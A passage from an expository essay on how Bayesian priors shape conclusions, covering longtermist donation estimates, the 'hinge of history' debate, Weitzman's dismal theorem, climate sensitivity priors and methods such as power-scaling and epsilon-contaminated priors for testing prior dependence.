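apart from an upper limit of 500 million years on how long they can stay. If they spread through the galaxy at a constant speed, the number of stars they have reached grows as t³. The integral of t³·e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so a tenfold fall in r can make the research 10,000 times as valuable. The next table gives its value as a multiple of the health programme's.

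| Yearly rate r | Earth only | Spreading at a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0001 | 3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The research has the higher expected value if r is below 0.000135 a year with space settlement, or below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ a year without it. The second threshold is proportional to p, and Tarsney mentions another estimate that implies a p of 10⁻⁷. That value would raise the threshold to 0.06 a year, and Tarsney doubts that r could be as high as 0.01.

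Nobody has data on r. He is fairly confident that it is below 10⁻² and sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰. Under a log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², and assuming space settlement, the ratio of the research's value to the health programme's has a median of 33,000 and a mean of about 9 billion. Lowering the bottom of the range to 10⁻⁹ raises the median to about 2.5 million and multiplies the mean by about 8,000, to 70 trillion.

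Tarsney avoided full distributions for this reason and instead asked for the smallest probability a reasonable person could give to a few favourable assumptions. He proposed at least 1 in 1,000 for space settlement and, given settlement, at least 1 in 1,000 for an r of 10⁻⁶ or less. These two assumptions make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Adding a one in a million chance that people will surround stars with computers running happy minds, and a 1 in 100 chance that they will travel at 80% of the speed of light, raises the minimum to 160 billion times the value of the health programme. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the probabilities of these last two might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make their contribution negligible. Tarsney thinks probabilities that small are overconfident, but admits that the evidence does not settle the matter.

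### Whether this is the most influential time

Donors can spend money on survival now or save it for later. If donors in some future century will have better opportunities or know more, present donors should perhaps invest the money and pass it on. The philosopher William MacAskill therefore asks whether we live at the most influential time, meaning the time when spending a given amount directly does the most expected good.

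MacAskill starts with a prior that shrinks as the future grows. If civilisation lasts for n centuries, the prior that this one is the most influential is 1/n. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, suggested a prior of about 1 in 100,000. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, counts people instead of centuries. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million, and if a trillion trillion are, it is 1 in 10¹⁸.

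He thinks the arguments for our importance are too weak to overcome such a prior. Perhaps one century in the past hundred would have looked just as decisive to a thoughtful person living in it, which limits the Bayes factor to about 100.

Toby Ord objected in a comment on the 2019 post that the result depends mostly on the prior. Some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once and prevent any later ones, so early times should get more probability than late ones. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next century a 1 in 2,000 chance of a decisive event after 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* without one. Measuring history in lives instead of years raises that chance to about 5%, because people now alive make up about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived. Jeffreys's prior halves both figures.

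In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) found a different weakness. MacAskill's figures assume an enormous future, but defenders of the claim usually think our time matters because humanity may not survive it. Mogensen points out that if the number of future people N is uncertain, the prior is the mean of 1/N, not 1 divided by the mean of N. The mean of N depends mostly on the largest possible futures, while the mean of 1/N depends mostly on the smallest. With the log-uniform prior from 10¹¹ to 10²⁴, the chance of being among the million most influential people is 1 in 3 million using the mean of 1/N, but 1 in 3 × 10¹⁶ using the mean of N. In Mogensen's own example, a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last is enough to make the prior at least 1 in 77,000.

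| Prior | Value | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 | Result with a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 10²⁴ people to come | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| MacAskill, 10¹⁴ people to come | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 1 in a million |
| MacAskill, by century | 1 in 100,000 | 11,000 | 0.1% |
| Mogensen, 10% chance of no successors | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 | 0.1% |
| Ord, by century | 1 in 2,000 | 220 | 5% |
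| Ord, by lives | 1 in 20 | 2 | 84% |

The answer therefore ranges from practically impossible to probable on the same evidence, partly because the rows concern different claims. Ord's prior is the probability that a decisive event happens this century, whether or not anyone now alive can influence it. MacAskill's is the probability that we are unusually able to do good.

In the discussion, MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule gives the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knows that billions will follow. Ord agreed that the rule would be wrong in that case, and said he would use it only when the total population is radically uncertain or when one event rules out later ones. He also conceded that his prior, applied to each century since humanity began, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that nothing decisive would have happened by now. Davidson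 found that Laplace's rule likewise makes AGI too probable in early trials. His remedy, a lower probability for the first trial, would also reduce Ord's figures.

Ord's best argument is that MacAskill's prior is too strong. If the future would otherwise be long, that prior makes extinction or a permanent seizure of power this century almost incredible before anyone has examined any weapons or technology. MacAskill can answer Mogensen by restricting his claim to the probability that we are highly influential and a vast future follows, which remains tiny. But a donor cannot know in advance that the future will be vast, because that depends on humanity's survival, which the donor hopes to influence. Mogensen's version of the question therefore seems better for deciding whether to spend on survival now.

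### The dismal theorem

The same problem arises with losses. An economist deciding how much to spend on avoiding a climate catastrophe has to average over outcomes far worse than any on record. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that uncertainty about the structure of the problem fattens the tail of bad outcomes even after Bayesian learning, and that this can matter more than the discount rate. His "dismal theorem" is the extreme case, in which the expected loss has no limit.

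A simple model shows how this happens. Let y be the change in the logarithm of consumption, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation σ that nobody knows. An economist has seen n past changes, whose squares add up to S, and gives σ the scale-invariant prior, 1/σ. The posterior density of σ is then proportional to

σ^(−(n+1))·e^(−S/(2σ²)).

To predict the next change, the economist averages the normal curve for y over this posterior. The result is proportional to

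(S + y²)^(−(n+1)/2),

which is Student's t distribution. A normal curve's tail falls faster than exponentially, but this one falls only as a power of y, because there is always some chance that σ is much larger than the past suggests.

The second ingredient is a utility function that economists often use, −C^(1−η)/(η − 1), where C is consumption and η, which exceeds 1, measures aversion to risk. When the logarithm of consumption falls by z, the loss of utility grows as e^((η−1)z). The expected loss is the integral of this loss times a probability that shrinks only as a power of z. The loss grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the integral is infinite for any number of observations. If σ were known, the integral would be finite.

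Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the answer finite. The next table shows the share of consumption that society would accept as a certain loss to avoid the risk, assuming η = 2 and three past changes of about 10% each.

| Lowest possible consumption, relative to today's | Share society would give up | Share if σ is known to be 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a million | 36% | 0.5% |
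| 1 in a billion | 99.3% | 0.5% |

The economist William Nordhaus (2010) accepts the mathematics but argues that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" on uncertainty and risk aversion. In the model above, σ must have no upper limit, and utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepted both conditions would have to give up nearly everything to avoid the slightest chance of consumption falling to almost nothing from any cause, such as an asteroid. Nordhaus also argued that society can learn as the climate changes and act before the worst happens, which the model omits by treating the future as a single gamble.

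The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that it makes little sense for an extra unit of consumption to become infinitely valuable as consumption falls. If its value has a limit, the expected loss is finite whatever the shape of the tail, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. This also happens in the model. With the floor at 1 in 100, a normal distribution with a known σ of 20% gives a share of 2%, compared with 1.7% for the heavy tail.

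Weitzman (2011) answered that he was far more committed to the "simple basic ideas" behind his approach than to its particular mathematics. The infinity is easy to remove, but the answer depends on the method used. In the table, moving the floor from one implausible level to another changes the result from 36% to 99.3%. Nobody has evidence about life at a millionth of today's consumption.

His point is strong when there are very few relevant observations. With 20 past changes of about 10% instead of three, the theorem still holds. But the tail then adds less than one percentage point to the share unless consumption can fall by a factor of about 10⁴⁶. An infinite expected loss can come from outcomes so extreme that they have no bearing on any decision. In practice, climate policy depends on how much the evidence limits the plausible range of warming and damage.

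### Four ways to limit the tail

Suppose a charity caps utility by valuing future people equally up to 10²⁰ and giving no value to any beyond that. Under the log-uniform prior from 10¹¹ to 10²⁴, the expected value is 3.4 × 10¹⁹. Raising the prior's upper limit to 10²⁷ adds only 36%, whereas without the cap it multiplies the mean by about 800. But raising the cap tenfold multiplies the expected value by almost eight, so the result now depends mainly on an arbitrary cap on value instead of an arbitrary limit on population. The charity must also be indifferent between a future with 10²⁰ people and one with 10,000 times as many.

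**A prior against large effects.** Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that donors should treat a calculated benefit as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior on how much good such projects usually do. Let the prior be normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose a rough calculation gives a benefit of X with a standard error equally large. The posterior mean is

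X/(1 + X²).

This peaks at one half when X is 1 and falls towards zero as X grows, so a large enough estimate counts for less than a modest one.

The result depends on the normal prior. The next table compares that prior with a lognormal and a Pareto prior, using an estimate with an error of one order of magnitude for both. The lognormal prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the Pareto prior starts at 1 with a = 1.

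| Prior on the benefit | Median after an estimate of 10⁶ | Median after an estimate of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| lognormal | 1,000 | 10⁶ |
| Pareto | 5,000 | 5 × 10⁹ |

Under the Pareto prior, the donor divides every large estimate by about 200, however large it is, so shrinkage doesn't protect against astronomical claims. The normal prior protects against them completely, but only because it assigns a benefit of a million almost no probability. A donor who held it would have passed over smallpox eradication if its benefits were that far above a typical project's.

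The economist Robin Hanson proposed a leverage penalty on claims that one person can decide the fate of very many others. If N people depend on one person's choice, hardly any of them can be in that person's position, so the prior probability of being in it should be about 1/N. The expected number of lives at stake is then N × 1/N, or about one, whatever the upper limit on N. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 1,000 raises that expected number to about 1,000.

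The penalty thus makes the answer depend on the evidence, but it also makes some true claims nearly impossible to believe. Suppose an astronomer finds an asteroid that will destroy humanity, and with it 10²⁴ future lives, unless she raises the alarm. To think this more likely than not, she would need evidence favoring it by more than 10²⁴ to 1. No one's instruments or memory are reliable enough to provide that.

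**Ignoring small probabilities.** A donor could instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. This does not change the mean future population under a log-uniform prior, because the largest futures are not improbable under that prior. It does affect estimates of what a donation achieves. Tarsney measures how much of the best and worst tails a donor must discard before the health programme beats the research on survival. On pessimistic but plausible assumptions, discarding a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough. Someone who puts p near 10⁻⁷ and expects a stable civilisation to settle the stars might have to discard 10⁻⁸ or more.

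No one has a good argument for a particular threshold below which to ignore probabilities. A threshold can also exclude each person's share of a large project even when it wouldn't exclude the whole project. On Tarsney's figures, each million-dollar grant changes the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which almost any threshold would exclude. Donors who each applied such a threshold to their own grant would therefore fund none of them, even though enough grants together would change the chance of survival by one percentage point.

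## When data outweigh the prior

Most scientists never state a prior, and for most measurements they don't need to. A chemist who weighs a sample on a good balance would get the same answer from any reasonable prior for its mass. Suppose the engineers testing the component run units until they fail instead of stopping after 30 hours. The table gives their median estimate of the average time to failure, in hours, under each of their three original priors, which all run from 1 to 1,000,000 hours.

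| Prior uniform in | One failure, after 1,000 hours | Ten failures, averaging 1,000 hours | A hundred failures, averaging 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| time, x | 41,000 | 1,150 | 1,014 |
| order of magnitude, log x | 1,400 | 1,030 | 1,003 |
| rate, 1/x | 600 | 940 | 993 |

The highest and lowest medians differ by a factor of nearly 70 after one failure and by 2% after a hundred.

### Stable estimation

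In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage explained when a person can ignore the exact shape of a prior, and called the principle stable estimation. The prior hardly matters if it is nearly flat where the likelihood is concentrated and not enormously higher anywhere else.

Suppose that under a flat prior, only a millionth of the posterior would lie outside some region. Suppose also that the actual prior density varies by at most 5% inside the region and is never more than 1,000 times as high outside it as inside. Then at most about 0.1% of the actual posterior lies outside the region, and treating the prior as flat distorts probabilities inside the region by only about 5%. Checking these conditions requires very little knowledge of the prior. Even a strongly biased prior does little harm if it gives reasonable weight to the values the data favour.

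Precise data make the first condition easy to meet, because any smooth curve is nearly flat over a short enough range. A 1/x density falls by a factor of a million between 1 and 1,000,000 hours, but by only 2% between 990 and 1,010 hours.

### Two convergence theorems

As independent observations accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal curve that does not depend on the prior (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). The curve is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. The Fisher information and the number of observations, n, determine its width, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

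The theorem requires a correct model, data that can distinguish the true value from all others, a prior density that is continuous and above zero around the true value, and a number of unknowns that stays fixed as the data grow. If the model is wrong, the posterior still narrows to a normal curve around the best-fitting value, but its width no longer measures the real uncertainty. The theorem usually fails with infinitely many unknowns, and in 1965 David Freedman found examples in which the posterior converges to the wrong answer.

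David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different kind of result in 1962, about two people with different priors who watch the same events forever. Their opinions about the future converge if they agree on which events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the stronger technical form, in which their probabilities for the entire future path converge and both are certain in advance that this will happen.

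Agreement on what is possible has to cover infinite sequences as well as finite ones. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, while another has a uniform prior over its chance of heads. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible. But the first gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half, and the second gives that probability 0, so the theorem does not apply to them. If the coin is biased, the first person will never learn this from the tosses.

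Neither theorem sets a limit on how long two people will take to agree. Blackwell and Dubins's result also applies only to forecasts of what the two will observe, and people can agree perfectly on those forecasts while disagreeing about the causes.

### A rule for errors measured in factors

One can calculate how fast the prior loses its influence. Suppose a measurement of x gives m, with a normally distributed error in ln x of standard deviation s. A log-uniform prior makes every value of ln x equally probable, so the posterior for ln x is normal and centred on ln m, and the posterior median of x is m.

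A uniform prior on x gives ln x a density proportional to x, which is e^(ln x). Writing u for ln x, the posterior is proportional to

e^u · e^(−(u − ln m)²/(2s²)).

Completing the square turns this into a normal curve with the same width, centred on ln m + s². Replacing the log-uniform prior with a uniform one therefore multiplies the posterior median by

e^(s²).

With n independent measurements, s² becomes s²/n. In the next table, an error of a factor of 2 means that s is ln 2, so about two thirds of measurements fall within a factor of 2 of the truth.

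| Error of each measurement | One measurement | Ten | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor of 2 | 1.6 | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| factor of 10 | 200 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| factor of 100 | 1.6 billion | 8.3 | 1.2 |

The rule assumes that both priors extend far beyond the reading. If they do not, the upper limit will reduce the very large figures in the first column, and the estimate will depend on that limit.

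The shift in ln x is s² and the width of the posterior is s, so the shift is s times the width. The choice between these two priors therefore matters little once the data determine x to well within a factor of e, or about 2.7. To keep the change in the median below 10%, the overall error must be no more than a factor of 1.36. If each measurement is uncertain by a factor of 10, this requires 56 measurements.

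By the same algebra, a prior with a 1/x² density gives a posterior median that is lower by a factor of e^(s²) than a log-uniform prior gives. This is why the donor with a Pareto prior divided every large estimate by about 200.

### Data that leave the prior in place

All of this assumes measurements with errors on both sides. Much of the evidence about rare or future events is that they have not happened yet, which limits the unknown from one side only. Like the component's 30-hour test, such evidence hardly distinguishes one very large value from another. To favour an average time to failure of a billion hours over a million by a factor of 10, the engineers would need 2.3 million hours without a failure, and each further order of magnitude would take ten times as long. Training runs that fall short of transformative AI likewise rule out only values at the bottom of the range.

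One failure changes this, because the likelihood then falls in proportion to 1/x for large x. Under a log-uniform prior, one failure makes the posterior proper without an upper limit on x, and a second makes its mean finite. Under a uniform prior, a proper posterior requires two failures and a finite mean requires three, so the 41,000 hours in the first table still depended on the upper limit of a million. Averages can also remain sensitive to the tail long after the median has settled, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

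More data cannot separate two quantities that affect the data only in combination. Suppose the engineers learn of failures only through a monitor that records each one with an unknown probability d. With enough data, the monitor's log gives them the rate of recorded failures, d/x, to any precision, but never d or x alone. Let their prior on x be log-uniform over a very wide range. If their prior on d is log-uniform from 0.001 to 1, its median is 0.032, and if it is uniform, its median is 0.5. Even unlimited data leave both priors on d unchanged, so the two estimates of x always differ by a factor of 16. Two engineers who hold these priors would still agree about every future entry in the log, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem requires. To determine x, somebody has to inspect some components by hand.

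Data can never outweigh a prior of zero, because no likelihood can raise it. Suppose the engineers were sure that the average could not exceed one million hours, but it is actually 10 million. They observe a hundred failures, averaging 10 million hours. Under their log-uniform prior, they are now 95% sure that the average lies between 996,700 and 1,000,000 hours, a narrow range that is about a tenth of the true value. If they had put even a millionth of their prior above the limit, the data would have outweighed the rest, because those failures favour 10 million hours over one million by a factor of more than 10²⁹⁰. Dennis Lindley advised leaving a little probability for anything that logic does not exclude. In a case like this, doing so would barely change the estimate even if the limit were correct.

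Finally, measurements can share an error. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, give the example of a thermometer with a standard error of 2°C. A second reading of the same water from an equally accurate instrument of a different kind reduces the error to 1.4°C, but a second reading from the same thermometer leaves it at 2°C because the mistake would be the same both times. If the second thermometer came from the same manufacturer, one would have to find out why such thermometers go wrong to know how much its reading helps.

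A shared error with standard deviation c adds c² to the exponent in the e^(s²) rule, regardless of the number of measurements. If each measurement has its own error of a factor of 10 and all of them share an error of a factor of 3, switching priors changes the median by a factor of 5.7 after ten measurements, 3.5 after a hundred, and at least 3.3 however many are taken.

### When the prior and the data conflict

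Sometimes the data are informative but point to a value that the prior made very unlikely. The posterior then depends on the tails of both the prior and the likelihood. Suppose an engineer's prior for the lifetime of a new component is centred on 1 hour, with a spread of one order of magnitude, and a test indicates 10¹⁰ hours, also with an error of one order of magnitude. The table compares normal distributions for the order of magnitude with Cauchy distributions, whose tails fall only as the inverse square of the distance from the centre.

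| Prior | Error of the test | Estimate, in hours |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 10⁵ |
| Cauchy | normal | 6 × 10⁹ |
| normal | Cauchy | 1.6 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | two peaks, near 1 and near 10¹⁰ |

If both distributions are normal, the estimate is halfway between the prior and the test, five standard deviations from each. The posterior is as narrow as it would have been if the two had agreed, so the engineer cannot detect the conflict from the posterior alone. If only one distribution has heavy tails, the estimate stays close to the other. Philip Dawid worked out conditions for this behaviour in 1973, and Anthony O'Hagan extended the theory to data containing outliers a few years later.

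Whether the data outweigh the prior depends on how heavy the prior's tails are on the logarithmic scale. A Pareto prior is heavy-tailed in x, but its density in ln x falls exponentially, too fast for the posterior to move all the way to the data.

Choosing which tail to make heavier means deciding whether to distrust the prior or the test when they disagree. An engineer who knows that test rigs sometimes break should give the test the heavier tail, but one who has never seen a component of this kind should give it to the prior. Repeating the test independently can make up for a bad choice. Even if the prior and every test have normal curves, ten independent tests that each indicated 10¹⁰ hours would raise the estimate from 10⁵ to about 10⁹.

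### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. Nearly all serious estimates lie between 1 and 10 degrees, a range of about one order of magnitude, compared with twenty or more for the rate at which life arises. Even so, climate scientists have argued about the prior for climate sensitivity for two decades.

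The physics offers two natural ways to describe the unknown. If doubling carbon dioxide traps F extra watts per square metre, and the Earth sheds λ more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, the sensitivity is

S = F/λ.

F is fairly well known, at about 4. A prior uniform in λ gives S a density proportional to 1/S², just as a prior uniform in the failure rate did for the time to failure.

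Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, showed that any probabilistic estimate of S depends critically on the investigators' prior assumptions as well as on the observations. They proposed choosing the prior to suit the purpose of the forecast, by making it uniform in the quantity being forecast. For warming this century, they obtained a range of 1.4 to 4.1 degrees, with a median of 2.4, and called it objectively determined.

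James Annan, a climate scientist, objected in *comment on frame et al* (2006) that this rule is inconsistent. Suppose a measurement gives X = 2, with a standard error of 0.5. If X is the quantity of interest, the rule gives a 2.3% chance that X exceeds 3. If X⁴ is the quantity of interest, the rule gives a 7.8% chance that X⁴ exceeds 81, which is the same event when X is positive. Annan added that a uniform prior is no more neutral here than it was for the component. He also thought people who ask for an estimate want one based on everything known, whereas a prior meant to express ignorance shows only what a single study would imply on its own.

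*Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (Curry, 2011) describes a paper in which Annan and Julia Hargreaves found that results from a uniform prior also depend strongly on its upper limit. This is because very high sensitivities all correspond to values of λ close to zero, which are hard to tell apart using the data. Sherwood and colleagues approximate the evidence from warming since the nineteenth century as a measurement of λ of 1.07, with a standard error of 0.55. On that evidence alone, the likelihood at an infinite sensitivity (λ = 0) is still 15% of its maximum. The table gives the resulting chance that S is above 6 degrees.

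| Prior uniform in | Upper limit 10 degrees | Upper limit 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| S | 41% | 64% |
| log S | 26% | 38% |
| λ | 14% | 19% |

Annan and Hargreaves preferred priors based on expert opinion, including a long-tailed Cauchy prior, and put the upper 95% limit on S close to 4 degrees. Curry was not persuaded, because she thinks climate models are too inadequate, and our ignorance too great, for any single probability distribution. She would rather use methods that assign a range of probabilities. Her objection to a confident upper limit had some merit in 2011, when much of that confidence came from expert opinion. Expert opinions about S are also hard to separate from the data, since most experts have already seen the temperature record.

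Many researchers had meanwhile been using a prior without knowing it. In *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, Annan and Hargreaves (2020) show that many published estimates from fairly informal methods can be reinterpreted as Bayesian. In one common method, researchers take the observed warming as known, draw the Earth's net heating at random from its measured distribution, and calculate the sensitivity S from the ratio of warming to heating. This amounts to a uniform prior on the heating, and so to a 1/S² prior on S.

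### Three lines of evidence

Sherwood and colleagues, who include Annan and Hargreaves, combined three lines of evidence: the physical understanding of separate feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and in the reflection of sunlight by ice; the warming since the nineteenth century; and the record of ancient climates, both colder and warmer than today's. If the errors are independent, the likelihoods multiply. Multiplying just the historical and feedback evidence reduces the likelihood of an infinite sensitivity from 15% to 0.2% of its peak. The cold of the last ice age provides the strongest evidence against high values, because a very sensitive planet should have cooled more than Earth did.

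Their main calculation puts a uniform prior on each feedback, which makes the prior on λ uniform too. This prior allows a negative λ, which would mean an unstable climate, so only the data can rule it out. For comparison, they also tried a prior uniform in S up to 20 degrees.

| Evidence and prior | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| all evidence, uniform in λ | 3.1 | 2.6 to 3.9 | 2.3 to 4.7 |
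| all evidence, uniform in S | 3.5 | 2.8 to 4.5 | 2.4 to 5.7 |
| without feedback evidence, uniform in λ | 3.1 | 2.4 to 4.1 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| without feedback evidence, uniform in S | 3.7 | 2.8 to 5.2 | 2.3 to 6.9 |

With all the evidence, changing the prior raises the median by 13%. The e^(s²) rule comes close, predicting 9%. Under this rule, going from a 1/S² density to a constant one multiplies the median by e^(2s²), and a 66% range from 2.6 to 3.9 implies that s is about 0.21. Without the feedback evidence, the rule predicts 17% and the actual increase is 19%. The upper tail is more sensitive to the prior than the median is. Changing the prior raises the 95th percentile by 1 degree with all the evidence, and by 1.7 degrees without the feedback evidence.

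Sherwood and colleagues also give a reason to prefer one prior over the other. Since λ is the sum of six feedbacks, a prior uniform in S requires those feedbacks to offset one another. In their version, each feedback has a correlation of −0.83 with the sum of the other five. Someone who held this prior would have to revise her view of the cloud feedback after learning something about the ice feedback, and Sherwood and colleagues know of no evidence for such a link. This seems a better argument than any appeal to ignorance, because it tests the prior against beliefs people already hold.

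They also checked for shared errors. The pattern in which the oceans warm affects cloud cover, so a mistake about that pattern would distort both the historical and the feedback evidence. Allowing for such a mistake widened the 90% range from those two lines from 2.2–6.9 degrees to 2.1–7.4. The effect is small because the shared part of the error has only a third of the variance of the feedback evidence's own error, and a sixth of the variance of the historical evidence's own error. Replacing many of the normal distributions with heavier-tailed ones also made little difference, widening the 90% range from all the evidence to 2.2–4.9 degrees, because heavy tails matter most when sources conflict and all three lines support similar values.

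In 1979 a committee of the US National Research Council put the sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still gave that as its likely range in 2013. In 2021 the panel narrowed it to between 2.5 and 4 degrees. But in 2022 the independent researcher Nicholas Lewis reworked Sherwood and colleagues' analysis with a different prior and revised inputs, and got a median of about 2.2 degrees, compared with their 3.1. That difference is more than twice the shift they found when they changed their own prior, so the choice of inputs probably now matters more than the choice of prior.

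## How to test a conclusion for dependence on the prior

Sherwood and colleagues measured how much their prior mattered by repeating the calculation with a different one. The same test is possible for most forecasts and risk estimates, and often takes only minutes.

### Five checks, starting with the quickest

The easiest test is to recompute the answer under several priors and name each one, so that readers can recognise their own. After the 30-hour test of the component, the chance that its average life is below 1,000 hours was 0.09%, 30% or 97%, depending on the prior's shape. This check can't reveal an error that all the chosen priors share. For example, the log-uniform and lognormal priors for the returns to AI research gave nearly the same answer, but they had the same median, and moving it changed the answer much more than changing the shape did.

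The next test is to move each end point of the prior by an order of magnitude. Adding one order to a log-uniform prior that spans 18 lowers the probability of any fixed interval inside it by only about 5% of its value, but adding it at the top multiplies the mean by 9.5. A single step is therefore enough to show that a mean is sensitive to the prior, but it can make a probability look less sensitive than it is. The lower limit on the rate of abiogenesis is uncertain by tens of orders of magnitude, so the analyst has to move it that far. If the answer keeps moving in one direction, as it did for abiogenesis, part of the conclusion comes from the choice of limit.

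A third check is to calculate how much each order of magnitude contributes to the answer. The mean future population came almost entirely from the top order, where nobody has any data. The safety system's estimated risk came mostly from failure probabilities above 1 in 10,000, and more testing could cover most of that region. This breakdown shows where to look for evidence, but not whether the prior gives that region the right weight.

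Checking the prior against what one already knows takes more thought. Suppose the manufacturer has released 20 earlier types of component, and none averaged less than 100 hours. The log-uniform prior gives a new type a one in three chance of averaging less than that. If the prior also described the earlier types, the chance that all 20 would average at least 100 hours would be (2/3)²⁰, or 0.03%, so the engineers should give short lives less weight. This check reveals assumptions that the analyst didn't know the prior contained, but only about quantities that somebody thinks to examine.

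The last check is to report the evidence separately from the prior. For example, readers can multiply their own prior odds by Kipping's Bayes factor of 13 for a rapid origin of life. But a Bayes factor compares only two hypotheses, and if either covers a range of values, the factor depends on the prior over those values. When there is only one unknown, publishing the whole likelihood is better. For more complicated models, *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses* (2017) proposes mapping the results over a range of possible specifications, so that any expert can find the posterior for their own specification.

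### Power-scaling

Statisticians have also developed formal methods. James Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can be run automatically. It raises the prior density to a power close to 1 and measures how far the posterior moves, then does the same to the likelihood. A power above 1 strengthens the prior or likelihood, and a power below 1 weakens it. For example, squaring the likelihood is roughly like collecting the same data twice, and squaring a normal prior divides its standard deviation by √2.

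Bayesian software usually represents a posterior by thousands of random draws. The method reweights these draws instead of fitting the model again, so it takes little computation. To raise the original prior density p(θ) to the power α, it gives each draw θ a weight of p(θ)^(α−1). Kallioinen and colleagues measure the distance between the old and new posteriors on a scale from 0 to 1 and treat a rate of change of 0.05 or more per doubling of α as a sign of sensitivity. For a normal posterior, that corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations.

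If changing the weight of the likelihood affects the estimate but changing the weight of the prior does not, the data dominate. If changing the weight of the prior affects the estimate and changing the weight of the likelihood hardly does, the data are weak. Suppose a researcher expects an event in about 1 case in 1,000, then observes 100 cases without one. With a beta prior of v = 1 and w = 999, the estimate is 1 in 1,100. Squaring the likelihood changes it to 1 in 1,200, while squaring the prior changes it to 1 in 2,098.

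If both matter, the prior and the data may be in conflict. In the earlier example, a prior centred on 1 hour and a test indicating 10¹⁰ hours gave an estimate of 10⁵ hours. Squaring the prior lowers that estimate to about 2,000 hours, and squaring the likelihood raises it to about 5 million.

Kallioinen and colleagues found a milder conflict in a model that predicts body fat from 13 measurements. They had given every coefficient the same prior. Its implications seemed reasonable when they checked them, and the posterior looked fine too, but power-scaling flagged the coefficient for wrist size. Wrists vary much less than waists, so the shared prior was unintentionally strict on the wrist coefficient. Rescaling the prior moved that coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. The researchers warn against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear, and say that a prior based on real knowledge may be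 worth keeping.

Power-scaling has a serious limitation for quantities that span many orders of magnitude. Raising a prior to a power can't move its end points, because a density of zero stays zero, and it doesn't change a flat prior at all. If the unknown is the exponent of the computation required for transformative AI, a log-uniform prior is flat, and power-scaling shows no sensitivity. If the unknown is the number of operations, the same prior has a density proportional to 1/x, and powers of 0.8 and 1.25 change the probability between 10²⁵ and 10²⁹ operations from 22% to 0.1% and 90% respectively. Neither result is useful. Power-scaling works better on a smooth prior such as a lognormal, but the analyst still has to move the end points by hand.

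### Letting part of the prior be anything

Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, start from an analyst who trusts a prior π₀ only up to a point. They consider every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where ε is the share of the prior that may be wrong and q, the "contamination", can be any distribution. If π₀ gives an event a probability of P₀, the event's probability under π lies between (1 − ε)P₀ and (1 − ε)P₀ + ε. To find such limits, one need only consider contaminations that put all their weight on a single value, because the rest are mixtures of these, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains.

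Data change the limits. Let P₀ now be the posterior probability under π₀, let m be the average likelihood under π₀, and let L be the highest likelihood anywhere in the event. The upper limit becomes

[(1 − ε)·m·P₀ + ε·L] / [(1 − ε)·m + ε·L].

For the lower limit, the numerator is only (1 − ε)·m·P₀, and L is the highest likelihood outside the event.

With 20% contamination of the log-uniform prior, the chance that the component's average life is below 1,000 hours starts between 40% and 60%. After the 30-hour test, it is between 22% and 48%, a wider range than before. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) calls this dilation. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, notes that such ranges also widen when the data conflict with the prior, because m is then small and the contamination has more influence. This widening is a useful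 sign of conflict that an ordinary posterior doesn't give.

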